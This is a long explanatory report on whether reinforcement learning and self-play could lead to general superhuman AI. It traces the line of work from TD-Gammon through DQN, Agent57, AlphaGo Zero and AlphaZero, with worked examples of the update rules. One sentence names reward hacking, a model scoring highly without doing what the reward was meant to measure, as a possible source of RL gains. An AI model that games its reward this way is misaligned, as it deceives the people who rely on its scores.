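# Whether scaled reinforcement learning with self-play leads to general superhuman capability

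## The question and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it so that it collects more reward. The reward is a number, such as the points in a video game or a 1 for a win at chess. Between 2013 and 2019, one line of research, most of it at the London company DeepMind, used RL to build programs that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Later programs practised against themselves until they played Go and chess better than any human, and the last of them planned its moves without being given the rules.

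Some researchers think that the same methods, run at a much larger scale, lead to systems better than people at nearly everything. Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up founded by David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on games, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through RL. In this report, general superhuman capability means exceeding the best humans at most cognitive tasks, including tasks on which the system did not train. A chess program that beats the world champion is superhuman at chess but falls far short of this definition.

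### A small example

In reinforcement learning, a program that learns tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) is called the agent. The environment is everything the program interacts with, here the board and the opponent. Placing a cross on an empty square is an action, and one full game is an episode. The reward is 1 if the program wins and 0 if it loses or draws. The program receives it only when the game is over, so the reward doesn't show which moves were good.

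The program keeps a table with an estimated value for each position. A position's value is the total future reward expected from there, which in this game is the chance of winning. A won game has value 1, a lost or drawn game has value 0, and every other entry starts at 0.5. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. This program's policy is to pick the move that leads to the position with the highest value, but to move at random now and then, because otherwise it would never learn about moves it has underrated.

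Learning consists of small corrections to the table. After each move the program shifts the value of the earlier position a little way towards the value of the later one:

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

The step size α is a small number, say 0.1. Suppose the program passes through position A, then position B, each valued at 0.5, and then wins. The value of B rises to 0.55. A does not change, because B was still at 0.5 when the program compared the two. If the next game goes the same way, A rises to 0.505 and B to 0.595. Over many games, the credit for winning spreads back from the last move to the first.

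Larger problems need two changes. First, rewards may arrive throughout the task, so the agent maximises the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. Second, tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, but Go has far more than any table could hold, so a neural network replaces the table. The network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and it also gives estimates for positions that did not come up in training. A system learns from scratch if its weights start out random and it is trained without human examples.

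### Self-play, tree search and learned models

The tic-tac-toe program needs an opponent. In self-play, copies or earlier versions of the program supply its opponents or tasks, so the opposition improves as the program does. In the asymmetric form, one role sets problems and another solves them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) notes that self-play requires a lot of computation and risks settling on an inferior strategy.

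Tree search means looking ahead by trying out sequences of moves and averaging the estimated results. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the idea of pairing search with a numerical evaluation of positions to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The chess program Deep Blue still relied on this approach when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programs of Deep Blue's generation tried to consider every move. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, instead samples the possibilities and deliberately skips some, which worked much better in Go.

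To plan ahead, an agent needs to know what would follow from each move. The rules of a board game provide this information, but most real situations have no such rules. The agent can instead plan with a learned model, which is a network trained to predict the consequences of an action. DeepMind's 2019 program MuZero predicts only what matters for the decision. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) explain this choice in *MuZero* by saying that it is more useful to know that an umbrella keeps you dry than to model the pattern of the raindrops.

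### The argument from the lineage

The case for expecting much more from these methods is an extrapolation from their history. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. RL methods became superhuman in one domain after another.
2. Each step removed something that people had previously supplied: hand-made features (the quantities a programmer thinks important, such as the safety of a king), then human games, then the rules.
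3. Strength rose with compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training and play.
4. So more scale will bring general ability.

A long record supports the first premise. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 manifesto for AI that learns mainly from its own experience, Silver and Sutton claim that RL "equalled or exceeded" human performance in board and card games (backgammon, Go, chess, poker and Stratego), video games (Atari, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Gran Turismo), handling a Rubik's cube and cooling data centres. The list therefore includes some tasks where RL only matched people. Some of the wins came sooner than expected. Plaat recalls that experts had thought top-level Go was at least ten years away when AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

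AlphaGo learned from human games and had knowledge of Go built into it. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents AlphaZero as a single generic algorithm that replaces the handcrafted knowledge of traditional game programs. MuZero then did without the rules. One human input, the reward, remained in all three systems. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave MuZero a reward of −1, 0 or +1 for a lost, drawn or won board game, and the game's own points in Atari.

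The evidence on compute is strongest in Go. When DeepMind's researchers raised a fully trained MuZero's planning time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move, its strength rose by more than 1,000 points on the Elo scale, which measures relative skill. Schrittwieser and colleagues compare this to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional; a player with a 1,000-point lead should score over 99% against the weaker one. Silver and Sutton credit AlphaZero with "potentially unlimited scalability" in network size and amount of practice as well as in compute used during play. On Atari, extra search improved MuZero's scores only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest may be due to a less accurate model.

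The conclusion does not follow logically from the premises, because the successes came in domains with a simulator and a clear reward, and the conclusion is about domains that may have neither. Silver and Sutton grant that the older agents never progressed from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. So one can accept the entire historical record and still reject the forecast. How reasonable that is depends a good deal on what "general" means.

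### Four meanings of "general"

Researchers use the word for at least four properties, which are easy to run together:

- A general algorithm: the same learning procedure works on many tasks, but each task needs its own training run.
- A general network: one trained network performs many tasks.
- Success on unseen tasks: the trained system copes with tasks that were absent from its training.
- Open-world ability: the system succeeds in an open world where nobody supplies the reward.

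AlphaZero's algorithm is more general than the networks it produces. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go. By contrast, a single large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind today's chatbots, can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. That breadth comes mostly from training on human text rather than from RL.

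Suppose the tic-tac-toe program faces an unseen task, a reversed game in which whoever gets three in a row loses. The learning procedure still works, and after enough new games the program will play the reversed game well. But its old table is worse than having no table, because it gives the highest values to exactly the positions that lose. A related problem arises when measuring real systems. DeepMind trained MuZero on each of 57 Atari games and scored it on the same game it had practised, with 200 million frames of experience per game even in the version designed to learn from less data. A high average score on those games doesn't show how a trained network would do on a 58th. Researchers therefore measure the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on tasks seen in training and on unseen tasks of the same kind.

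MuZero also shows how a general algorithm can lack open-world ability. Without a game result or points, its training procedure has nothing to adjust the network towards. Much human work has no such score. An assistant meant to improve someone's fitness could read their heart rate, sleep and step count, but a person has to decide how to combine these into a measure of fitness and notice when that measure is wrong. Silver and Sutton propose that a network could assemble the reward from such signals and that the user's feedback could correct it. This would considerably reduce the human contribution but not eliminate it.

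When a paper's title calls an algorithm "general", it normally uses the word in the first of these senses, and correctly so. The argument from the lineage needs more than that, because it moves from premises about general algorithms to a conclusion about unseen tasks and the open world.

### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

People who expect a great deal from RL hold different views. The strong thesis is that RL and self-play from scratch, given enough compute, are sufficient for general superhuman capability. The weak thesis is that RL and self-play are what take pretrained models past human level. A pretrained model is a network that has first learned to predict large amounts of human-made text or other data, as LLMs do.

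Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* states the strong thesis most plainly. It describes the company's planned "superlearner" as a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." This is an investor's announcement, not a technical specification, but it fits what Silver has said about his aims. In a WIRED interview relayed by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, his standard for superintelligence was that it could find new kinds of science, technology, government or economics unaided. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers LLMs fundamentally limited because they rely on human knowledge, but that some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much more progress from LLMs.

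The best evidence for the strong thesis would be a system that started from random weights, saw no human examples, and then did well on tasks unlike those it had practised. It would also help a great deal if the generalisation gap shrank steadily as compute grew, and if the system made progress on tasks for which nobody had written a reward. A superhuman result in one more game would add little, since there are already many such results.

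Evidence against the strong thesis is harder to specify, because "enough compute" sets no limit, so any failure can be blamed on too little compute. Trends are more informative than single failures. The thesis would look weak if the generalisation gap stayed the same while compute grew a hundredfold, or if people still had to build a new simulator and a new reward for every new domain. It would also look weak if the practice environments did not contain the information that the wider tasks require, as Go does not contain the information needed to learn chemistry.

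The line between the two theses blurs when an agent's experience includes other people or their writing. Silver and Sutton point out that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. An agent that began with random weights and then taught itself to read a library would have had no pretraining, but it would have learned a lot from what people wrote. Its success would support the claim that pretraining is dispensable but would not show that human knowledge is dispensable.

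The weak thesis allows human data from the start, so systems trained on human work can provide evidence for it. AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker provided a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by a reliable automatic check. In 2024 the program reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Such a result is relevant to the weak thesis but provides very little evidence about the strong one, because the program started with human proofs. More decisive support for the weak thesis would come from pretrained models that surpass the best professionals only with RL, especially if the improvement extended to work that no automatic check can grade.

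Several findings would be evidence against the weak thesis. RL might only make a model more reliable at producing answers it could already give on some attempts. The gains might be limited to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Or they might come from reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

The weak thesis would also be wrong if pretrained models passed human level mainly by some other route. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four pathways from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence: scaling models and data, shifts to a new technological paradigm, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. RL could contribute to any of them. A test of the weak thesis therefore has to compare the same model with and without the RL stage, because a superhuman score alone does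 not show which part of the training produced it.

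## Learning games from reward alone, 1992–2020

### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated how a backgammon game would end from a given position. After each roll, the program scored the position each legal move would produce and played the move with the best score. The same network played both sides, and its weights started random.

Like the tic-tac-toe program, TD-Gammon learned by shifting the value of a position towards the value of the next one. It also corrected its estimates for earlier positions, by an amount that shrank with each step back. If the shrinking factor is one half, the previous position gets half the correction and the one before that gets a quarter. Credit for a win therefore reaches the early moves sooner.

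This looked unpromising at first because random play on both sides produced games of hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 between people. According to *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), the network learned elementary tactics, such as hitting an opponent's exposed pieces, within a few thousand games and more sophisticated ideas after tens of thousands. One version received only the number of pieces at each location, with no hints about strategy. After 200,000 games, it played at a strong intermediate level, about as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games.

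The versions of TD-Gammon that challenged the best players also used Neurogammon's hand-made features, and from version 2.0 they searched a short way ahead. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players in 1991, and version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 then lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. These results show near parity, although later papers often call TD-Gammon superhuman. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's leading players, did consider its judgement of complex positions far better than his own. Because of TD-Gammon, a risky opening move that nearly all experts had played after certain rolls for 30 years virtually disappeared from tournaments.

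Tesauro thought the dice had helped. They pushed games into positions the program would not have chosen, so it explored more of the game. Without dice, a program that plays itself may keep revisiting a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. Dice also help random players finish games, and the program gets no reward to learn from until a game ends. Finally, dice make the values of positions smoother, because a small change in a backgammon position changes the chance of winning only slightly, while a chess position under perfect play is won, lost or drawn. Tesauro expected that games without dice would need an artificial source of randomness.

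Early attempts to apply the approach that had succeeded in backgammon to chess, Go and checkers were less successful. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes a widespread belief that the approach worked only in backgammon.

### Q-learning

TD-Gammon could compare moves because it had the rules and could work out the position after each one. A program that sees only the screen of a video game can't do this. Q-learning, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* traces to a 1992 paper by Watkins and Dayan, gets around the problem by giving a value to each action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action, the program corrects its estimate:

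Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the program just received, s′ is the next situation, and "max" means the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The step size α and the discount factor γ work as before.

In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the program's estimate for "move left" is 2.0. It moves left, the ball breaks a brick for 1 point, and the three actions available next have estimates of 1.5, 2.2 and 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7. With α = 0.1, the estimate for "move left" rises to 2.0 + 0.1 × (3.7 − 2.0) = 2.17.

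The formula uses the best next action even if the program then makes a random move. Q-learning can therefore learn about good play from experience it collected while playing badly, including experience that is long out of date.

### The deep Q-network

DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, combined Q-learning with a neural network that took the screen image as input. Earlier programs of this kind had mostly relied on hand-made features. DQN received the last four frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. The network produced an estimate of future reward for each joystick action. The program's actions were entirely random at the start of training, and the random share fell to one in ten over the first million frames. These random actions provided some of the variety that dice had provided in backgammon.

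The reward was the change in the game's score. Because some games award thousands of points and others only a few, DeepMind counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. This let DeepMind use the same settings for all games, but as a result the program could not tell a large reward from a small one.

Earlier researchers had found that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning its estimates run out of control instead of settling. One cause is that successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that learns from them in order keeps adjusting to one short stretch of play. Another is that the network's current estimates determine what data it gets next. Mnih and colleagues give the example of a program that prefers to move left, so most of its new data comes from the left side until its preference switches. A third is that the training target contains the network's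 own estimates, so it moves whenever the network changes.

DQN dealt with the first two problems through experience replay. The program stored its most recent million frames of experience and trained on small random samples of them, which mixed old and new situations. The 2015 version dealt with the moving target by computing the targets with a copy of the main network, called the target network, which stayed fixed for a while before a newer copy replaced it.

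David Silver's slides for a talk at ICLR (2015), a machine-learning conference, give scores with and without the two additions:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

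Replay made the larger difference in every game except Seaquest, and all five games needed both additions for the best score.

### Forty-nine games

The 2013 version of DQN played seven games, beating all earlier learning programs on six and an expert human player on three. In February 2015 DeepMind published results in *Nature* for 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN did better than previous machine-learning methods on 43 of them. DeepMind also compared DQN with a professional games tester, on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the tester's score as 100%. DQN scored above 75%, which the researchers treated as human level, in 29 games, though the tester still scored higher in some of these.

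The tester had practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on 50 million frames per game. It received only every fourth frame, so this corresponds to 200 million frames of play, or about 38 days without a break. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that people come to Breakout already knowing how to bounce a ball off a wall, while DQN had to learn everything from the pixels and the score. It did find a clever strategy in Breakout, digging a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it and knock out bricks.

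DQN did less well on a different test. The scores in *Nature* came from games that began at the normal starting point, after a short random delay. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also includes scores for games that began from situations reached by human players. In Asterix, where DQN had been just short of the 75% mark, it now scored 124.5 points, compared with 164.5 for random play and 7,536 for a human. In Breakout it still far outscored the human, 303.9 to 27.9. So in some games DQN had learned to play well mainly from the situations its own play produced.

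### Montezuma's Revenge and sparse reward

DQN's worst result was in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored close to zero, no better than random play. The player guides an explorer through an underground temple and earns the first points by reaching a key. To get there, the explorer has to climb down ladders, cross by a rope and jump over a rolling skull, and most mistakes are fatal.

Researchers call a reward sparse when almost all actions bring no reward. In the Q-learning formula, r is then zero until the program first reaches the key, and the estimates for later situations contain no information about the key either. The correction therefore gives the program no reason to prefer a step towards the key over a step into a pit, so it has to find the key by chance. If reaching it required ten particular choices in a row from 18 joystick actions, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion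 attempts. In Breakout, by contrast, a randomly moving paddle soon hits the ball, and the first brick earns points immediately.

One remedy was to start training games from points that human players had reached, some of them presumably much closer to a reward. Hosu and Rebedea (2016) did this in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, and scores improved substantially in Montezuma's Revenge and in Private Eye, another game with few rewards. But the method relies on human play, and the argument from the lineage is that RL can do without such input.

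### Agent57

DeepMind's Agent57 solved the problem without human examples, by giving the program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, compute this bonus from two measures of novelty. The first compares the current screen with a memory of the same episode, and it drops quickly if the program stays where it has already been. The second covers the whole of training and fades slowly as a type of screen becomes familiar. It acts as a multiplier between 1 and 5. The program then learns from a combined reward:

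combined reward = game reward + β × (novelty within the episode × long-term multiplier)

If the novelty within the episode is 0.4, the multiplier is 2 and β is 0.3, a step that earns no points still brings a reward of 0.24. Raising β increases the reward for novelty, and when β is zero the program is rewarded only for points.

Some games are hard for a reason that curiosity alone would not have solved. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and the game adds a five-second penalty for each missed gate, but only at the end of the run. The program has to work out which of its much earlier actions caused the penalty, a problem called credit assignment. To do this, it needs a discount factor (γ) very close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of its value, while with γ = 0.9999 it counts for about 90%. Badia and colleagues found that an older agent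 could beat the human score in Skiing with the higher discount factor, but it made training very unstable across the full set of games.

Agent57 therefore trained 32 policies with different combinations of β and γ. At the start of each episode, a simple procedure chose one, mostly favouring those that had recently scored well in the game itself. In several games, it first chose exploratory policies that looked only a short way ahead, and later chose ones that sought points over a longer horizon.

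Agent57 was the first deep RL agent to beat the human score on all 57 Atari games in the by-then standard set. MuZero had a higher average score but beat the human score on only 51, and in Venture it did no better than random play. Agent57 passed the human score in its first 51 games within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge and other games that are hard to explore took longer, and Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at the Atari's 60 frames per second.

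The amount of training needed soon fell. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent built on Agent57. In the game Alien, MEME scored about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had only about 3,100 after a billion. But Agent57 reached about 253,000 after 90 billion frames, so very long training still improved scores.

### How good was the human?

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes the human score that these agents beat as a beginner's level and calls claims of superhuman play based on it misleading. On the scale where the human tester scores 100%, the median world record across 58 games is about 4,400%. Agent57's median was 1,933% on a slightly different set of games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) likewise argues that agents should be called superhuman only if they beat human world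 records.

The standard is also uneven. In Skiing the tester was good enough that a perfect run would score only 108%, while MuZero reached more than 27,000% in Beam Rider. An average over all the games therefore mostly reflects those where the tester did badly. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may understate what people can do and that all agents at the time were far from optimal play in some games. Agent57 beat the tester on every game, which ruled out the complete failures that a high average can hide but did not show that it could beat the best players.

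### One algorithm, a separate network for each game

By 2020, researchers had shown that one learning algorithm with one set of settings could handle dozens of quite different games. The evidence for this is good, because DeepMind chose DQN's settings using just five games and kept them fixed for the other 44. People also no longer had to decide which features of the screen mattered, whereas Tesauro had chosen features of the backgammon board for the strongest versions of TD-Gammon.

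Researchers still supplied the score and a simulator that could run for as long as training required. Smaller hints were also common. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that most research using a harder version of the Atari test still gives the program only the joystick actions that have an effect in the game being played, which should make learning easier.

DeepMind used the same DQN algorithm on all 49 games but trained a new network for each, so each network specialized in one game. These results, like MuZero's Atari scores, don't show how well an agent would play unseen games or levels, which researchers began to test systematically only later. Learning one game also didn't reduce the training needed for the next, since DQN started Pong with random weights even after 38 days of Breakout.

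## Go, chess and shogi through self-play and search, 2016–2018

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Self-play had produced a strong backgammon program in the early 1990s, but early programs that learned Go this way only reached a weak amateur level. This was partly because an unfinished Go position is very hard to judge, whereas in chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Plaat notes that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn from databases of human games or from self-play.

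*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used two neural networks. The policy network gave a probability for each possible move. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it with reinforcement learning. The value network estimated who would win from a given position and was trained on games that the policy network played against itself.

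AlphaGo combined the two networks with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network narrowed the search to likely moves, and the value network evaluated the positions they led to. The program also played fast, rough games, called rollouts, from those positions to the end and counted who won. It chose the moves in rollouts using features that people had designed.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-sized board. It also won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks, and its value network learned from games the complete program played against itself. In January 2017, a later version, AlphaGo Master, won 60 online games against top professionals without losing any. Master still began training on human games and used hand-made features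 and rollouts.

### AlphaGo Zero's network and search

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which did without all three of these human inputs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with a single one that started from random weights. Its input was the position of the stones over the last eight moves and the colour of the player to move. For a position s, the network f produces two outputs:

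(p, v) = f(s)

The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The second, v, is the predicted result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

Before each move, the program runs a search made up of many simulations. For every move a in a position s that the search has already examined, the program stores three numbers. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, called the prior. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move so far. Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each position, the simulation follows the move with the highest score:

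score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(s, a))

"Total visits" is the sum of N over all moves available in the position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first part of the score favours moves that have turned out well. The second part is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

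Suppose a position has two moves, c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.30. Move B has a prior of 0.4, 20 visits and an average value of 0.20. Their scores are:

A: 0.30 + 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.374

B: 0.20 + 0.4 × 10 / 21 = 0.390

The search therefore tries B, although A has the better average. If this simulation ends in a position worth −0.22, B's average falls to 0.18 and its score to about 0.363. A's score stays at about 0.374, so the next simulation goes to A. The search thus spends most of its simulations on the better move but keeps checking the other one.

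A simulation continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position once, without rollouts, and the program adds it to the tree with its priors. The program then updates the averages and visit counts of all the moves that led there.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. For the first 30 moves of each training game, it picked moves at random in proportion to their visit counts in the search, so a move with 80% of the visits had an 80% chance of being played. After that it always played the most visited move. DeepMind also mixed random noise into the priors at the start of each search. Tesauro had expected games without dice to need an artificial source of randomness, and these two methods provided it.

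### Why imitating the search improves the network

Each position from a self-play game becomes a training example with two targets. The list π contains the share of visits that each move received in the search, and z is the final result of the game, +1 or −1, for the player whose turn it was. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the targets:

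loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + k × ‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is lowest when the network's probability for each move equals that move's share of the search's visits. The third is a small penalty on large weights, with k = 0.0001, which helps stop the network from memorising its examples.

If the network forecast 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the search gave 80% of its visits to move A and 20% to move B, while the network had assigned them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the second term is about 0.59. It would fall to about 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched the search's visit shares. Training therefore raises the forecast and shifts probability from B to A.

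The method works because the search usually finds better moves than the network suggests alone. Suppose the network gives a high probability to a move that loses a large group of stones five moves later. The simulations reach the positions where the stones are gone, which the network easily evaluates as bad. The move's average value falls, and most of the visits go to other moves. Training then lowers the probability the network gives the move before any search. The next time a similar position comes up, the search starts from a better suggestion and can use its 1,600 simulations to look further into the good moves.

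The training could be circular, since the network's own values guide the search that trains it, but the results of finished games correct those values. Near the end of a game, many simulations reach a final position, which the program scores by the rules. The network therefore learns accurate values for late positions first, and these gradually improve its estimates for earlier ones, as credit spread backwards in the tic-tac-toe table.

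This procedure is a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. With an exact table of values, no round of policy iteration can make the policy worse. AlphaGo Zero had no such guarantee, because a neural network only approximates the table. DeepMind therefore played each new version against the best one so far for 400 games, and used the new version to generate training games only if it won more than 55%. Silver and colleagues found that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had suggested.

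### AlphaGo Zero's results

The first of DeepMind's two training runs for AlphaGo Zero lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, with two hours of thinking time per player. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

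The second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, it reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that had beaten Fan Hui.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, having it play the move to which it gave the highest probability. This version's rating was 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program's. So even after 29 million training games, much of the program's strength still came from looking ahead during play.

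AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours, it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It learned in a different order from people, however. Ladders, long chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

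### Human games compared with self-play

To find out what self-play contributed, DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate moves from a database of games between humans, mostly amateurs. This network was stronger at first, but the self-play version overtook it within 24 hours.

The imitating network remained better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network after three days of training. But the self-play network predicted the winners of these games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. Together, these results suggest that it was playing differently from people, not just making fewer mistakes.

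This is good evidence that self-play can go beyond imitation, but it doesn't show that human games are harmful, because the imitating network was not trained further through self-play. The match with AlphaGo Master is a closer test, since Master began with human games and then used the same RL algorithm. But Master also had hand-made features and rollouts, so its defeat doesn't show which of the human inputs made it weaker, if any did. A better experiment would give two otherwise identical programs the same amount of self-play, starting one from random weights and the other from a network trained on human games.

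The comparison shows that human games were unnecessary for superhuman Go. It is one of the best results for the strong thesis, though it covers only one game.

### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on Go's symmetry. If you rotate or reflect a Go board, the best move rotates or reflects with it, so DeepMind could turn every training position into eight. Chess doesn't have this symmetry, because pawns only move forward and castling differs between the two sides of the board.

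AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, did not use this trick, so the same algorithm could learn chess, shogi and Go. It predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games often end in a draw. DeepMind also dropped the 400-game test and trained one network continuously. The settings were the same for all three games, except that the amount of random noise depended on the typical number of legal moves.

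| Program | Human games | Hand-made features and rollouts | Go's symmetries | Exact rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero (2017) | No | No | No | Yes |

DeepMind then played 100 games against a leading program in each game, with one minute per move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* gives the following results:

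| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because DeepMind used a lot of hardware. It generated the games on 5,000 TPUs and trained the networks on 64 newer ones. For chess, nine hours on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip. The Go opponent was the smaller AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days, not the stronger version trained for 40 days.

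AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than its opponents. In chess it searched about 80,000 per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. Stockfish used alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides always choose their best move and skips lines that can't affect the result. It passes the single best value up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move. AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so some of the errors cancel out. DeepMind suggested that this is why the search worked well with a neural network, which can evaluate positions subtly but sometimes makes odd mistakes.

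### The dispute over the Stockfish match

Chess programmers disputed whether the match had been fair. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, objected to the fixed minute per move, because Stockfish normally allots more time to positions that need it. He also thought one gigabyte was far too little memory for 64 threads. Stockfish uses this memory to store analysed positions so that it doesn't have to analyse them again. The version in the match was also about a year old, and critics complained that it had no opening book, a stored list of good first moves.

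AlphaZero scored 64%, counting draws as half a win, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. That margin was small enough for these objections to matter, since better settings could plausibly have closed some of it. In the preprint, AlphaZero also won 100-game matches starting from each of the 12 most popular human openings, which partly addresses the objection about openings.

In December 2018 DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game rematch between AlphaZero and Stockfish in the journal *Science*. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book.

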